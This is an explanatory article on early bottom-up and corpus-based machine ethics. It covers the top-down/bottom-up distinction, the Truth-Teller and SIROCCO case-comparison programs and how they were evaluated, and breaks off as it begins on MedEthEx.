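# Bottom-up and corpus-based approaches in early machine ethics

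## The division between top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

Machine ethics is research on building computers that can make moral judgments or help people make them. In much of the early work, researchers started with an ethical theory and looked for ways to turn it into software. From the mid-1990s to about 2017, a few researchers instead tried to get moral judgments out of examples. Some collected professional ethics cases and wrote programs to compare them. Others trained programs on small sets of cases that people had already judged. A group at Hokkaido University in Japan used a corpus (a large stored body of text) taken from the web, and searched it for the emotional and social consequences that people mention when they write about an act.

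Work of this kind is usually called "bottom-up". The term is part of a division between top-down and bottom-up approaches that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out in 2005, and it fits the example-based systems imperfectly.

### What the field set out to do

In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit argued for the field on engineering grounds. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine and different companies supply its parts, so nobody can fully predict how it will act in a new situation. Because designers therefore cannot approve every choice in advance, the machine needs its own way to assess its options.

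Their mundane examples included the driverless train and a credit card company's computer that blocked Allen's card after he had driven from Texas to California without using it. They granted that being refused a tank of fuel matters little, but asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

Allen and colleagues postponed the question of whether a machine could ever be truly moral. They wanted an artificial moral agent, a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it selects an action, whether or not it understands them. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, distinguished two degrees of morality in machines. A machine has "operational morality" when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and programmed a suitable response to each. It has "functional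 morality" when it can assess a moral challenge that nobody prepared it for. Researchers in machine ethics mostly aimed for functional morality.

The field's first builders met near Washington in November 2005 at the Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics. AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, named Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen as co-chairs. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, a talk given in December 2006, Wallach (2007) called the symposium the first machine ethics conference AAAI had sponsored. The only earlier workshops to deal much with the subject were ones he had co-chaired in Germany over three summers, and it was a minor topic there.

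AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers. Many are philosophical, on topics such as Asimov's laws, utilitarian robots, duty-based ethics and the legal status of machines. But every line of example-based work described above also had a paper there. Bruce McLaren drew lessons from two programs that reason about ethics cases, one of them the engineering-ethics system SIROCCO. Marcello Guarini presented a neural network trained on moral cases. The Andersons and Armen presented the work on duties behind their medical adviser MedEthEx, and Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of the Hokkaido group asked what statistics could do for ethics.

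Wallach counted only three presentations at the symposium that related to implementations at all, and thought them pretty primitive. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the organisers had rejected, complained in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation except Guarini's worked in terms of logic. That is an overstatement, since it ignores the case-based and statistical papers. His complaint about the lack of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to rewards, holds up better, since none of the nineteen titles mentions it. Even so, AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) traced much of the field's work back to the meeting's discussions.

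### The definitions

In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach discussed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for making artificial agents act as if they were moral agents, and the criteria of success that suit different strategies. The terms were already in use. Wallach also credits a 2000 paper by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser.

A few years later, Wallach, Franklin and Allen defined these approaches most carefully in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. A top-down approach takes an ethical theory specified beforehand, works out what a computer would need to apply it, and uses that analysis to guide the design. The theory may be a philosopher's, such as utilitarianism, or a list like the Ten Commandments. A bottom-up approach may also involve a theory, but its designers can use it only to specify the system's task, not how the system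 performs it. An engineer who wants a robot to treat people fairly, and trains it until it does, is therefore still working bottom-up as long as no rule of fairness guides the robot's choices. A hybrid approach combines stated principles with learning, and its designers have to specify how the two interact.

Wallach and Allen built their book *Moral Machines* (2009) on this division. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book sorts existing research into the same three groups, then argues for more work on emotion and on robots that imitate the structure of human thought. Wallach, Franklin and Allen called the contrast between top-down and bottom-up helpful but "somewhat simplistic".

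### A household robot's decision

Allen and colleagues asked whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid when this delays its owner's tasks. Suppose the owner has sent the robot to the shops and expects it home by one o'clock to make lunch. On the way back, the robot comes across a stranger who has fallen on the pavement and cannot get up. The numbers below are illustrative.

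A top-down design might apply utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The program lists its options, stopping and walking on, then adds up the value of each option's consequences, weighted by their probability. If help is worth 8 units to the stranger and there is a 50% chance that nobody else will come, the expected gain from stopping is 4. A late lunch is a certain loss of 1 unit for the owner, so stopping has a net value of 3 and the robot stops. If the owner is waiting for insulin instead, and the delay has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20 units, the expected loss is 6 and the robot walks on.

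Another top-down design could use the laws that science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his robots. They forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and they rank obedience to humans below that. If the bag holds lunch, the robot stops, because preventing harm ranks above the owner's order. If it holds insulin, either choice may let a human come to harm, and the laws contain no ranking of one harm against another.

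A robot with a bottom-up design learns from examples or feedback instead of being given the sum or the ranking. Its trainers might run it through thousands of simulated errands, rewarding some choices and penalising others, until it reliably stops for a person on the ground and walks past a person who only wants to chat. Or they could collect a few hundred past episodes, describe each by a handful of features (how badly off the stranger was, how urgent the errand was, whether other people were near), and record a human verdict on each. The program then follows the verdicts on the episodes most like the present one. The robot's choice in the insulin case depends on whether the training episodes included anything similar.

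Designers can build a hybrid in more than one way. They could write down two duties, to help people in need and to carry out the owner's instructions, and have the program learn from judged cases how much weight to give each. Or they could have a trained system propose an action, then check it against a fixed principle, for instance that the robot never leaves an injured person before calling for help. In the insulin case, the trained system proposes walking on, but the principle blocks this until the robot has called an ambulance, and the robot then goes home.

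All of these robots would probably stop if only lunch were at stake. They differ in what an engineer would have to repair after a bad choice. The engineer would have to correct the estimates in the utilitarian robot, and the laws or their order in the Asimov robot. For the trained robot, the engineer would have to find out which examples were missing or misleading, which is harder to do by reading the program.

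### The case against top-down designs

The oldest worry about top-down approaches is that rules can conflict, and Asimov wrote many stories about this. Allen and colleagues stated more generally that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or fail to recommend any.

Utilitarianism avoids conflicts between rules by having only one, but it is hard to compute. An act's consequences continue indefinitely, so a program has to stop calculating them at some point. Yale Scientific, a student magazine that profiled Wallach's work, asked how far into the future a machine should calculate.

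Wallach and colleagues held that every top-down theory also runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a program to determine which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. The robot on the pavement would need to know enough about human psychology to tell a person in pain from one sitting down to rest, know what its own actions would lead to, and judge whether it had enough information to act. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down ethical theorising was "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions".

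I think this argument counts against a machine that applies a complete moral theory to every situation, but it has much less force against a narrow machine with a few well-chosen rules. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gave good grounds for not treating it as a refutation of top-down design in general. Luís Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already programmed a version of the doctrine of double effect, which roughly allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. They chose the principle because it matched judgments about runaway-trolley dilemmas that people from varied backgrounds share, and their program could explain its decisions in terms people understand. Ronald Arkin's work on military robots avoided general moral theory by starting from the internationally agreed rules of war. Wallach also allowed that one ethical framework can predominate within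 a single domain, such as medicine or finance.

Allen and colleagues also raised an awkward question for their own side. If nobody can implement an ethical theory as a program, how does the theory guide human beings?

### The case against bottom-up designs

Building from the bottom up is attractive because designers do not have to settle which moral theory is correct before starting. Wallach and colleagues also valued the flexibility of such systems, which can take in many kinds of input. Wallach expected that skills acquired this way, if anyone managed to produce them, would be well integrated into the rest of the machine.

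Wallach (2007) doubted that anyone would do this soon. Evolution and learning are slow, even in a computer that can run many generations of simulated agents in a few seconds. Defining the goal is a more serious problem. An engineer who trains a chess program knows what counts as winning, but Wallach asked his audience how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral" to a system that evolves by selection. Designers who could state that criterion exactly would already have most of a top-down theory, and if they cannot state it, it is unclear what the system is learning.

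Wallach and Allen warned in *Moral Machines* that an agent whose moral capacities evolved in a virtual world may not do well in the physical one. The reviewer replied that plenty of software never enters the physical world, and that a program that respects privacy in a database should be easier to build than a robot that respects it in a house. Allen and colleagues considered raising a machine through stages, as children develop, but pointed out that this process is not very reliable at producing moral human beings.

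Given these objections on both sides, the theorists expected hybrid approaches to prevail eventually. Engineers already combine top-down analysis with bottom-up assembly when they build complicated machines. The *Moral Machines* chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) found a philosophical model for this combination in the virtues, the character traits central to Aristotle's ethics. A designer can describe honesty explicitly, but people acquire it through practice. However, Colin Allen said in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) that researchers were a long way from being able to build hybrid moral agents as sophisticated as those he had in mind.

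### Where the example-based systems fit

Wallach and his co-authors used "bottom-up" mostly for simulated evolution, robots that build complex behaviour from simple reactions, and agents that learn from reward or develop as children do. In a typical case, the philosopher Peter Danielson used computer simulations to study how social values emerge among artificial creatures. Wallach said in his talk that researchers had hardly applied machine learning to moral development yet.

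None of the systems that started from stored cases or web text was an agent exploring a world. People also did much of the moral work before the programs ran, by choosing the features of each case, devising the codes that described it, or compiling the lists of words that would count as signs of approval or blame. A strict reader could call all of these systems hybrids. Wallach and colleagues went further with the work of the Andersons and Armen. Although that program learned from experts' verdicts, they listed the work among implementations of top-down theories because the duties the program weighed came from a philosopher.

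The terms have since come to be used more loosely. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) proposed two routes to moral AI, one extending game theory and one applying machine learning to sets of human judgments, and compared them with the top-down and bottom-up distinction. The paper illustrated the learning route with a table in which each case is a row of features marked present or absent, followed by a yes or a no, though someone still has to choose the features. In the broad sense now common, a design is bottom-up if it gets its moral judgments from examples, feedback or experience without a theory fixed in advance. This sense is useful as long as one also considers how much each system's builders put in by hand.

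Several of the builders used case-based reasoning, a general technique for solving a new problem by comparing it with similar past cases. The program needs a common vocabulary for describing cases and a measure of similarity. It retrieves the most similar stored cases and reports what they share with the new one and where they differ. It may then apply the old solution to the new case or leave that step to a person.

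Casuistry is the corresponding method in ethics. A casuist starts from a case that people regard as settled and asks whether the new case differs from it in any way that matters. For example, nearly everyone agrees that one should stop for an unconscious child. To decide whether one should also stop for an adult with a twisted ankle who has already phoned a friend, the casuist compares the two cases and need not derive the answer from a general principle.

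A prima facie duty, a term from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, is one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. A robot's duty to bring the shopping home on time, for example, gives way when someone is lying injured. Allen and colleagues described the idea to engineers as a "soft" constraint, which a program may stretch in pursuit of other goals, unlike a hard constraint, which it must never violate. Ross gave no formula for deciding which of two conflicting duties is weightier. Judged cases might provide a way to decide, and MedEthEx was an attempt to use them for this.

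### How to score a moral program

It was unclear from the start what should count as success. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. They recognized that this might set the standard too low, since human conduct is often bad.

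Later tests of example-based systems used a plainer method, comparing a program's verdicts with those of human raters. Some of them report precision, recall and F-score. Suppose raters have judged 100 acts and called 40 of them wrong. A program labels 30 acts as wrong, and the raters agree about 24 of those. Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right, here 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the right answers that the program finds, here 24 out of 40, or 0.60. The F-score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

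F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The F-score can distinguish between programs that an ordinary average would rate equally. A program that labels all 100 acts as wrong finds all 40 that the raters judged wrong, so its recall is 1.00, but its precision is only 0.40. The ordinary average is 0.70, the same as for the better program, but the F-score is lower, at 0.57. All of these figures measure agreement with the raters, so if the raters share a prejudice, a program that reproduces it gets a higher score.

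## Programs that compare and retrieve professional ethics cases

The earliest example-based systems left the decision to the reader, so they produced no verdicts that could be scored against human raters. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, of the University of Pittsburgh, wrote Truth-Teller, a program that takes two dilemmas about telling the truth and prints a few paragraphs on their similarities and differences. Their next program, SIROCCO, takes a new case in engineering ethics and searches an archive of past rulings for relevant material.

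In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995), McLaren and Ashley classed practical ethics, like law, as a "weak analytic domain", where people must justify their decisions with arguments but cannot prove them correct. Lawyers argue by comparing a dispute with decided and hypothetical cases. Some medical ethicists had recently revived casuistry, or moral reasoning by comparing cases, and McLaren and Ashley were investigating whether those ethicists' accounts of it could help in designing software.

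The ethicist Carson Strong gave one such account. In his procedure, a doctor with a moral problem first identifies the relevant principles and professional duties, then the available courses of action. Next, the doctor identifies the factors that make cases of this type differ morally. For each course of action, the doctor finds a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that action would be justified, and finally asks which paradigm is closest to the present case. Suppose a family asks a surgeon to hide a poor prognosis from a patient. The paradigm for hiding it might be a patient who has said she does not want to know, and the paradigm for disclosing it might be a patient who must choose a treatment next week. The surgeon then judges which of these her own patient resembles more.

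Truth-Teller does only the kind of comparison this last step requires. A person supplies both cases, and the program does not look for paradigms or determine which one should govern.

### How Truth-Teller represents a dilemma

A person has to prepare a formal description of each dilemma for Truth-Teller by hand, because the program cannot read a story. The description identifies the person who must decide whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. It also records how these people are related, using a taxonomy of about 80 relationships (family members, sellers and customers, acquaintances) that the program can group under broader headings such as high trust or authority.

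The possible actions come next. One is always to tell the truth, and another is to lie or keep silent. Some cases have a third option. Rick, for example, knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

The description attaches reasons to each action. McLaren and Ashley arranged the possible reasons in a hierarchy adapted from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book on lying, in which every specific reason falls under one of four general ones: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Each reason also has a level of "criticality", meaning how grave the consequences are, and the program records whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it.

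Their main example compares two people. Victor is a young lawyer with his own practice, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind he has never handled. Should he tell the client that he is inexperienced? Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Should he ignore it? The two descriptions contain these reasons:

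| | Reasons to tell the truth | Reasons to keep silent |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know of his inexperience; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Financial gain; professional status |
| Terry | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules | Competitive advantage for his team; sparing Sammie distress |

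By this point, somebody has already made many of the moral judgments, including that Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience and that the wish to spare Sammie distress counts as a reason. If the person who prepares the description forgets a reason, the program cannot detect the omission.

### From two lists of reasons to a comparison

Truth-Teller first aligns the two descriptions by pairing their corresponding parts. Victor and Terry can both tell the truth, so the program links those two actions. It then tries to pair their reasons. Victor's reasons about disclosure and Terry's reason about the rules of the game differ, but they all descend from fairness in the hierarchy, so the program links them as an abstract match. Terry's wish to set the children an example has no counterpart in Victor's case, and the program marks it as a distinction.

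The second phase, qualification, adjusts how much each reason counts. Using rules of thumb written by the programmers, the program labels the client's right to know of Victor's inexperience as principled and altruistic, with average criticality. It rates trust and duty as high because the relationship is between a professional adviser and a client. Terry's fairness reason gets the same labels, except that trust and duty are average, since a coach owes players on other teams less than a lawyer owes a client. The program then compares the linked reasons and finds fairness stronger in Victor's case.

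McLaren and Ashley gave an exact rule for "stronger". Reason X is stronger than reason Y if it meets either of two conditions:

- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X is ahead of Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and behind Y on none of them.

The second condition needs no numerical weights. If one reason involves more trust but is selfish, and the other involves less trust but is altruistic, the rule ranks neither above the other. This is sensible without an agreed scale, but it means the program cannot resolve many of the trade-offs that make a dilemma hard. The two conditions can also conflict, since a grave but selfish reason could be stronger than a minor but altruistic one under the first condition and weaker under the second.

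In the third phase, marshaling, Truth-Teller classifies the comparison into one of five categories and selects material to suit it. Two dilemmas may be comparable because they share reasons both for and against telling the truth, or because their possible consequences are similarly grave. They may share reasons on one side only. Or they may be incomparable, either because they have no similar reasons for the same action or because their consequences differ too much in gravity. The Victor and Terry cases fall into the first category, so the program puts their shared reasons first and then collects the points that make truth-telling better supported in one case or the other.

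The last phase, interpretation, turns this material into English by following a network of sentence patterns. The printed comparison begins with what the two men share. Fairness gives both of them reasons to speak up, and both stand to benefit from silence. It then gives an argument for each side. Victor's duty of fairness is stronger because his client trusts him more. But Terry has children to set an example for, his competitive advantage is probably small, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and altruistic, whereas Victor partly wants goodwill to use later.

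Truth-Teller's text about Victor's case changes greatly when the program compares it with a different dilemma. McLaren and Ashley also paired Victor with Josh, who recognises a man from the newspaper as a murderer. The man has killed two of his three former wives and asks Josh where the third lives. Truth-Teller classes this pair as incomparable because a life depends on Josh's answer. Its text opens with that difference and lists Victor's reasons as far less critical, but does not compare the two men's cases for honesty. A program that only counted shared features would have had no basis for changing its approach.

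### How ethicists graded the comparisons

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 22 comparisons of cases from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. Truth-Teller had written 20 of them, about randomly selected pairs of cases, and the other two came from a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The ethicists knew that the set contained both human and computer texts, but not which were which or how many there were of each. McLaren and Ashley asked them to grade the comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates and to overlook clumsy grammar.

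| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, five comparisons with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts did better on every measure, but much of the difference came from one of the two. That text scored 9.0, 8.8 and 8.8, so the other must have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures.

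McLaren and Ashley mainly wanted to find out whether the program's comparisons were at least within the range of human ones, and they called it "somewhat successful". They acknowledged that two human texts were too few, and that nobody had written comparisons of the same pairs of cases the program had compared. As a result, a grader's preference for one text over another may reflect the cases as much as the reasoning.

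The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the ethicists graded five comparisons as a set. Each comparison, including the two described above, was between Victor's case and another case. Context sensitivity was the program's weakest score in the first experiment but its strongest in the second. McLaren and Ashley thought that the graders could recognise the program's sensitivity more easily when they saw one case compared with several others. That is plausible, since graders can't tell from a single text whether it would have changed with the circumstances. But the graders gave one mark to the whole set, and the experiment had no human texts for comparison, so the higher figures are weak evidence of better performance.

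One of the five graders was Carson Strong, whose procedure had helped inspire the project. He was qualified to judge, but he may have graded favorably because he already believed in case comparison. A grader who thinks that ethics consists in applying principles might have given lower marks to any text of this kind, whether a person or a program wrote it.

The builders learned more about what to fix from the ethicists' written comments than from their scores. Several ethicists objected that Truth-Teller never considered hypothetical changes to the facts. A human adviser would ask what Terry should do if Sammie were two years over the limit, or if the league had already heard about it. The ethicists also tended to distrust the abstract matches, and one questioned whether professional status and financial gain belong together under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley allowed that the structure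 of their hierarchy might be at fault. They also considered the more troubling possibility that people reflecting on moral dilemmas usually look for exact matches of reasons or principles. If so, some of the similarities the program finds would be true but of no interest.

### The engineers' rulings behind SIROCCO

A user must choose both of the cases that Truth-Teller compares. Someone with a real problem must first find relevant past cases, and McLaren and Ashley moved to engineering ethics to work on the problem of finding them.

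Engineers in the United States have an unusually good archive of ethics cases to compare and retrieve. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to particular circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, all licensed engineers. The board has issued more than 650 opinions, which engineers can now search by subject, keyword, year or section of the code.

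An opinion describes a situation, usually with unnamed engineers, followed by one or more questions about whether someone acted ethically. The board discusses the provisions of the code it considers relevant, often refers to its own earlier cases, and answers the questions. Several provisions can apply to one case, and they may support different answers. For example, NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* lists a 2022 case about the design of a lawn irrigation system under both the duty to the public and the duty to be a faithful agent of a client or employer.

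McLaren and Ashley (1999) described an early version of SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes). They intended it for engineers and students who have to analyse a new case. The user describes the facts, and the program returns provisions of the code and past cases that may be relevant.

### How the board gives a provision its meaning

The word "operationalized" in the name refers to the project's main idea. Engineers can easily accept a provision such as the one requiring them to hold public safety paramount, but it is difficult to apply because it does not specify how likely a danger has to be, whether warning the client is enough, or what an engineer should do if the client ignores the warning.

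McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, drew on the distinction in logic between intensional and extensional definitions. An intensional definition states a condition that everything under a term must meet. For example, "divisible by two" defines "even number", and a program can apply that condition to any number. An extensional definition lists the things that the term covers. McLaren and Ashley held that in some fields it is nearly impossible to define principles intensionally so that they can be applied by deduction. But after studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions, they came to think that the people who write them define the principles extensionally over time, by explaining case after case.

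Suppose the board writes that an engineer violated the safety provision because he found a dangerous defect, reported it to his client, and did nothing further when the client refused to act. This is an operationalization, because it connects an abstract provision to three particular facts and their order. The next opinion might connect the same provision to an engineer who approved drawings under pressure from an employer. Neither opinion defines "paramount" in general terms, but a reader of thirty such opinions will have a fair idea of when the board is likely to invoke the provision.

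Cases can also be connected to each other. The board usually cites an earlier opinion because the two cases share some feature, and when it lets one provision outweigh another, it shows how it handles that conflict. SIROCCO stores these links along with the facts, so a later search can use the board's reasoning as well as its description of events.

### One case from input to output

As with Truth-Teller, people first have to translate the cases, here into a language that McLaren and Ashley devised and called limited but expressive. In it, a case becomes a chronology of simple facts. Each fact records who did what, and when relative to the other facts. McLaren and Ashley also built a web tool that guides the person entering a case and helps keep the descriptions consistent, since two people can easily describe the same event differently.

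The board's Case 90-5 can serve as an illustration, with both the encoding and the search simplified. Tenants are suing the owner of their apartment building over defects that make it unpleasant to live in. A chronology might go like this:

1. The tenants sue the owner.
2. The owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect the building and testify for the owner.
3. The engineer finds structural defects that he believes are an immediate danger to the tenants, and that the lawsuit does not mention.
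4. The engineer tells the lawyer.
5. The lawyer tells the engineer to keep the finding confidential because of the lawsuit.
6. The engineer complies.

The person entering the case marks the sixth fact as the one in question because the board has to decide whether the engineer was right to keep quiet.

SIROCCO searches in two stages. The first compares the kinds of fact in the new case with those in every stored case and keeps the cases with the largest overlap. This quick but crude comparison would retrieve earlier cases in which an engineer learned of a danger, but it could also retrieve a dispute over an expert witness's fee, because that dispute, like the new case, involves a lawyer, a lawsuit and a hired engineer. It also cannot distinguish an engineer who warns a reluctant client from a client who warns a reluctant engineer.

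The second stage examines the structure of the remaining cases. It tries to pair each important fact in an old case with a fact in the new one so that the people keep the same roles throughout and the events happen in a compatible order. The crude stage comes first because doing this for a whole archive would take much more computation. The second stage eliminates the fee dispute, which has people who match the lawyer and the engineer but nobody who discovers a danger and agrees to hide it.

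The board's Case 76-4 should survive. A company hired an engineer to study the waste it discharged into a river, and he concluded that the discharge would bring the water below the legal standard. The company paid him, ended his contract, and told him not to write a report. He later learned that it had assured a public hearing that the discharge was acceptable. The board held that he had to tell the authorities what he had found. The case concerns a river rather than an apartment building, but in both cases an engineer working for a client discovers a danger to the public and the client wants him to keep quiet about it.

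SIROCCO uses the operationalizations to find provisions that might apply to a new case. If the board tied the provision on public safety to the engineer's discovery and the client's demand in the river case, SIROCCO can check whether the apartment case has corresponding facts. It has them, so the provision becomes a candidate. The provisions on loyalty to clients and on confidential information become candidates in the same way. Because the board gave public safety priority in the river case, the program can also flag that the same priority might apply here.

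The user therefore receives a list of provisions and past cases, with some hints about how they conflict, but no answer to the question about the sixth fact. The board concluded that the engineer acted unethically in failing to inform the tenants and the public authorities, but a user could use the same list to defend the engineer's silence, starting with the provision on confidentiality.

### Testing the suggestions against the board's citations

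SIROCCO outputs a list of references, so the obvious test is to give it cases that the board has decided, without the board's discussion, and compare its suggestions with the provisions and cases that the board cited. McLaren used the F-score and counted matches in two ways. An exact match requires the same provision or case that the board cited, while an inexact match also allows a closely related one, such as a neighbouring provision about the same duty.

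The choice between exact and inexact matching can change the F-score substantially. Suppose the board cited four items and the program suggests six, two of which are on the board's list. Precision is 2 out of 6 and recall is 2 out of 4, which gives an exact F-score of 0.40. If two more of the suggestions are closely related to the two items the program missed, precision rises to 4 out of 6 and recall to 4 out of 4, and the inexact F-score is 0.80. The exact score underrates a program that finds a near-equivalent provision, while the inexact score depends on somebody's opinion of which provisions are near-equivalents.

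In their first experiment, McLaren and Ashley examined only the surface stage and tested how much its results changed when the description of a case changed slightly. This was a sensible place to start because if a small difference in wording between two encoders changed the set of cases retrieved, the second stage could not correct the result.

McLaren and Ashley reported that, in their main experiment, a program with operationalization knowledge predicted the relevant principles and past cases more accurately than competing methods without it. McLaren gave the longest account of the work in a 2003 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. There, SIROCCO outperformed a search program that worked on the full text of the opinions, but this alone would not show why, since SIROCCO also had careful descriptions made by hand. The more informative comparison was an ablation, which removed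 SIROCCO's operationalization knowledge but kept the same cases and encoded facts. This version was less accurate, so the board's habit of tying provisions to facts contains information about which provisions it will cite next.

*ProEthica* (2026) describes a later system that, like SIROCCO, compares professional dilemmas with codes and precedents. It uses large language models to extract nine kinds of component from the text of a case, including roles, obligations and events, and so automates much of the encoding that people did in McLaren's project. In one evaluation of the method, a search over these components was more likely than a search comparing passages of text to find the precedents that ethics boards had cited, which suggests that representing cases in a structured form still helps.

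Agreement with a board's citations is an imperfect measure of a program's usefulness. The board cites only what its argument needs, so a suggestion it never mentioned counts as an error even if an experienced engineer would have found it useful. The scores therefore understate usefulness. In another respect the test is too easy, because the same board wrote both the opinions that supplied the stored links and those that served as the answer key. SIROCCO could score well by reproducing the board's citation habits, including any bad ones.

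The archive also includes opinions from before 1980. NSPE keeps these only for historical purposes and warns that they may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. The volumes that McLaren and Ashley used go back to 1958. An old case can still be a good analogy for a new one, as the river case shows, but a program that correctly predicts the board's citations may give an engineer bad advice if those citations are outdated.

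More fundamentally, people can cite the same provisions and reach different conclusions. Two board members who disagree about the engineer in the apartment case would cite many of the same provisions, one to argue that safety comes first and the other that a client's confidences deserve protection. A high score shows that the program can identify the issues in dispute. It is not evidence that the program, or anyone who relies on it, will reach the board's verdict, let alone that the verdict is right.

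### Why the programs advise

McLaren (2006) opens *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* by asking how machines can support humans in ethical reasoning or, more ambitiously, replace them. McLaren called this as difficult a task as any that AI researchers face. A later version of the article, published under the same title in 2011, describes three obstacles. Ethical principles are too abstract to apply by formal deduction. Philosophers have never agreed on a single theory, and a programmer who picks one must still add simplifying assumptions and personal interpretations to make it computable. The beliefs that people bring to moral decisions vary greatly, are only partly understood, and are often inseparable from their religion.

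These are strong reasons against letting a program decide, but they are much weaker against a program that retrieves material for a person to consider. SIROCCO can find earlier cases in which the board faced a similar conflict without settling whether loyalty or safety matters more. Its mistakes also do less harm. An irrelevant case wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, whereas following a wrong verdict may leave people living in a dangerous building.

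In his paper for the 2005 symposium on machine ethics, McLaren also proposed an intelligent ethics tutor based on one of the two models. Students need practice in comparing cases, which they would not get from a tutor that told them the answer.

However, advising differs from deciding only in degree. A busy engineer who sees six suggested cases will probably not look for a seventh, so the program's choice of cases influences the engineer's decision even though the program never outputs a decision itself. A missing case does more harm than an irrelevant one, since the user can't tell that it is missing. Truth-Teller goes further by describing Terry's reasons as purely altruistic and one of Victor's as selfish, which is already a moral assessment of the two men.

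For machine ethics, the stronger objection is that advice is useful only when there is a person to act on it. Allen, Wallach and Smit had justified the field with machines such as driverless trains, which have to choose an action when nobody is available to consult. Neither of McLaren's programs could make ethical decisions for such a machine. They are better evidence on the more modest question of whether a computer can organise moral precedents well enough to help a person decide.

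### What the programs did not learn

Summaries of machine ethics sometimes give the impression that McLaren trained his programs. *Computational Models of Morality*, for instance, lists his case-based reasoning among "machine learning techniques", next to Guarini's neural networks. Computer scientists do often treat a program that stores examples and looks up the most similar ones as a simple kind of learner, and SIROCCO does gain something from every case that people add to its archive.

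Neither Truth-Teller nor SIROCCO was trained in today's sense, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a program's internal numbers to reduce its errors on many examples. McLaren and Ashley wrote Truth-Teller's hierarchy of reasons, its rules for strengthening and weakening reasons, and its definition of a stronger reason. Truth-Teller also could not have learned verdicts from its cases, because the case descriptions do not say what Victor or Terry ought to do. For SIROCCO, people read the board's opinions and encoded the links between provisions and facts, which the program then found and reused.

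Truth-Teller's closest equivalent to a training loop was revision by its programmers, McLaren and Ashley. They built a version, asked ethicists to criticise its output, and planned to review the criticisms before writing the next version. When a grader objected that professional status and financial gain were a poor match, the program could not adjust its own hierarchy, so McLaren and Ashley had to decide whether the grader was right and, if so, change the hierarchy themselves.

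## Programs that generalise from small sets of judged cases

MedEthEx gives a verdict on a case, which SIROCCO leaves to its user. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen gave the program four medical cases with the right answers. From these it derived a rule that also decides fourteen other cases. At about the same time, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on very short stories about killing and allowing to die.

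McLaren and Ashley held that a moral principle gets its meaning case by case. Anderson and Anderson (2014) took the opposite view in *GenEth*. They argued that although a full list of right choices would probably be too long to write down, a rule can be short because only a few ethically relevant features determine which of two actions is better. They wanted a program to find that rule.

### A patient refuses treatment

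The team's first program, Jeremy, needed no examples because it applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism directly. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and names the action with the highest total. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, dropped this theory because most ethicists think it permits violating one person's rights whenever doing so produces a higher total.

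They moved to Ross's prima facie duties and used cases on which ethicists agree to look for a procedure for settling conflicts between the duties. They argued that without such a procedure, anyone could justify what they already wanted to do by claiming that the duty supporting it was weightier.

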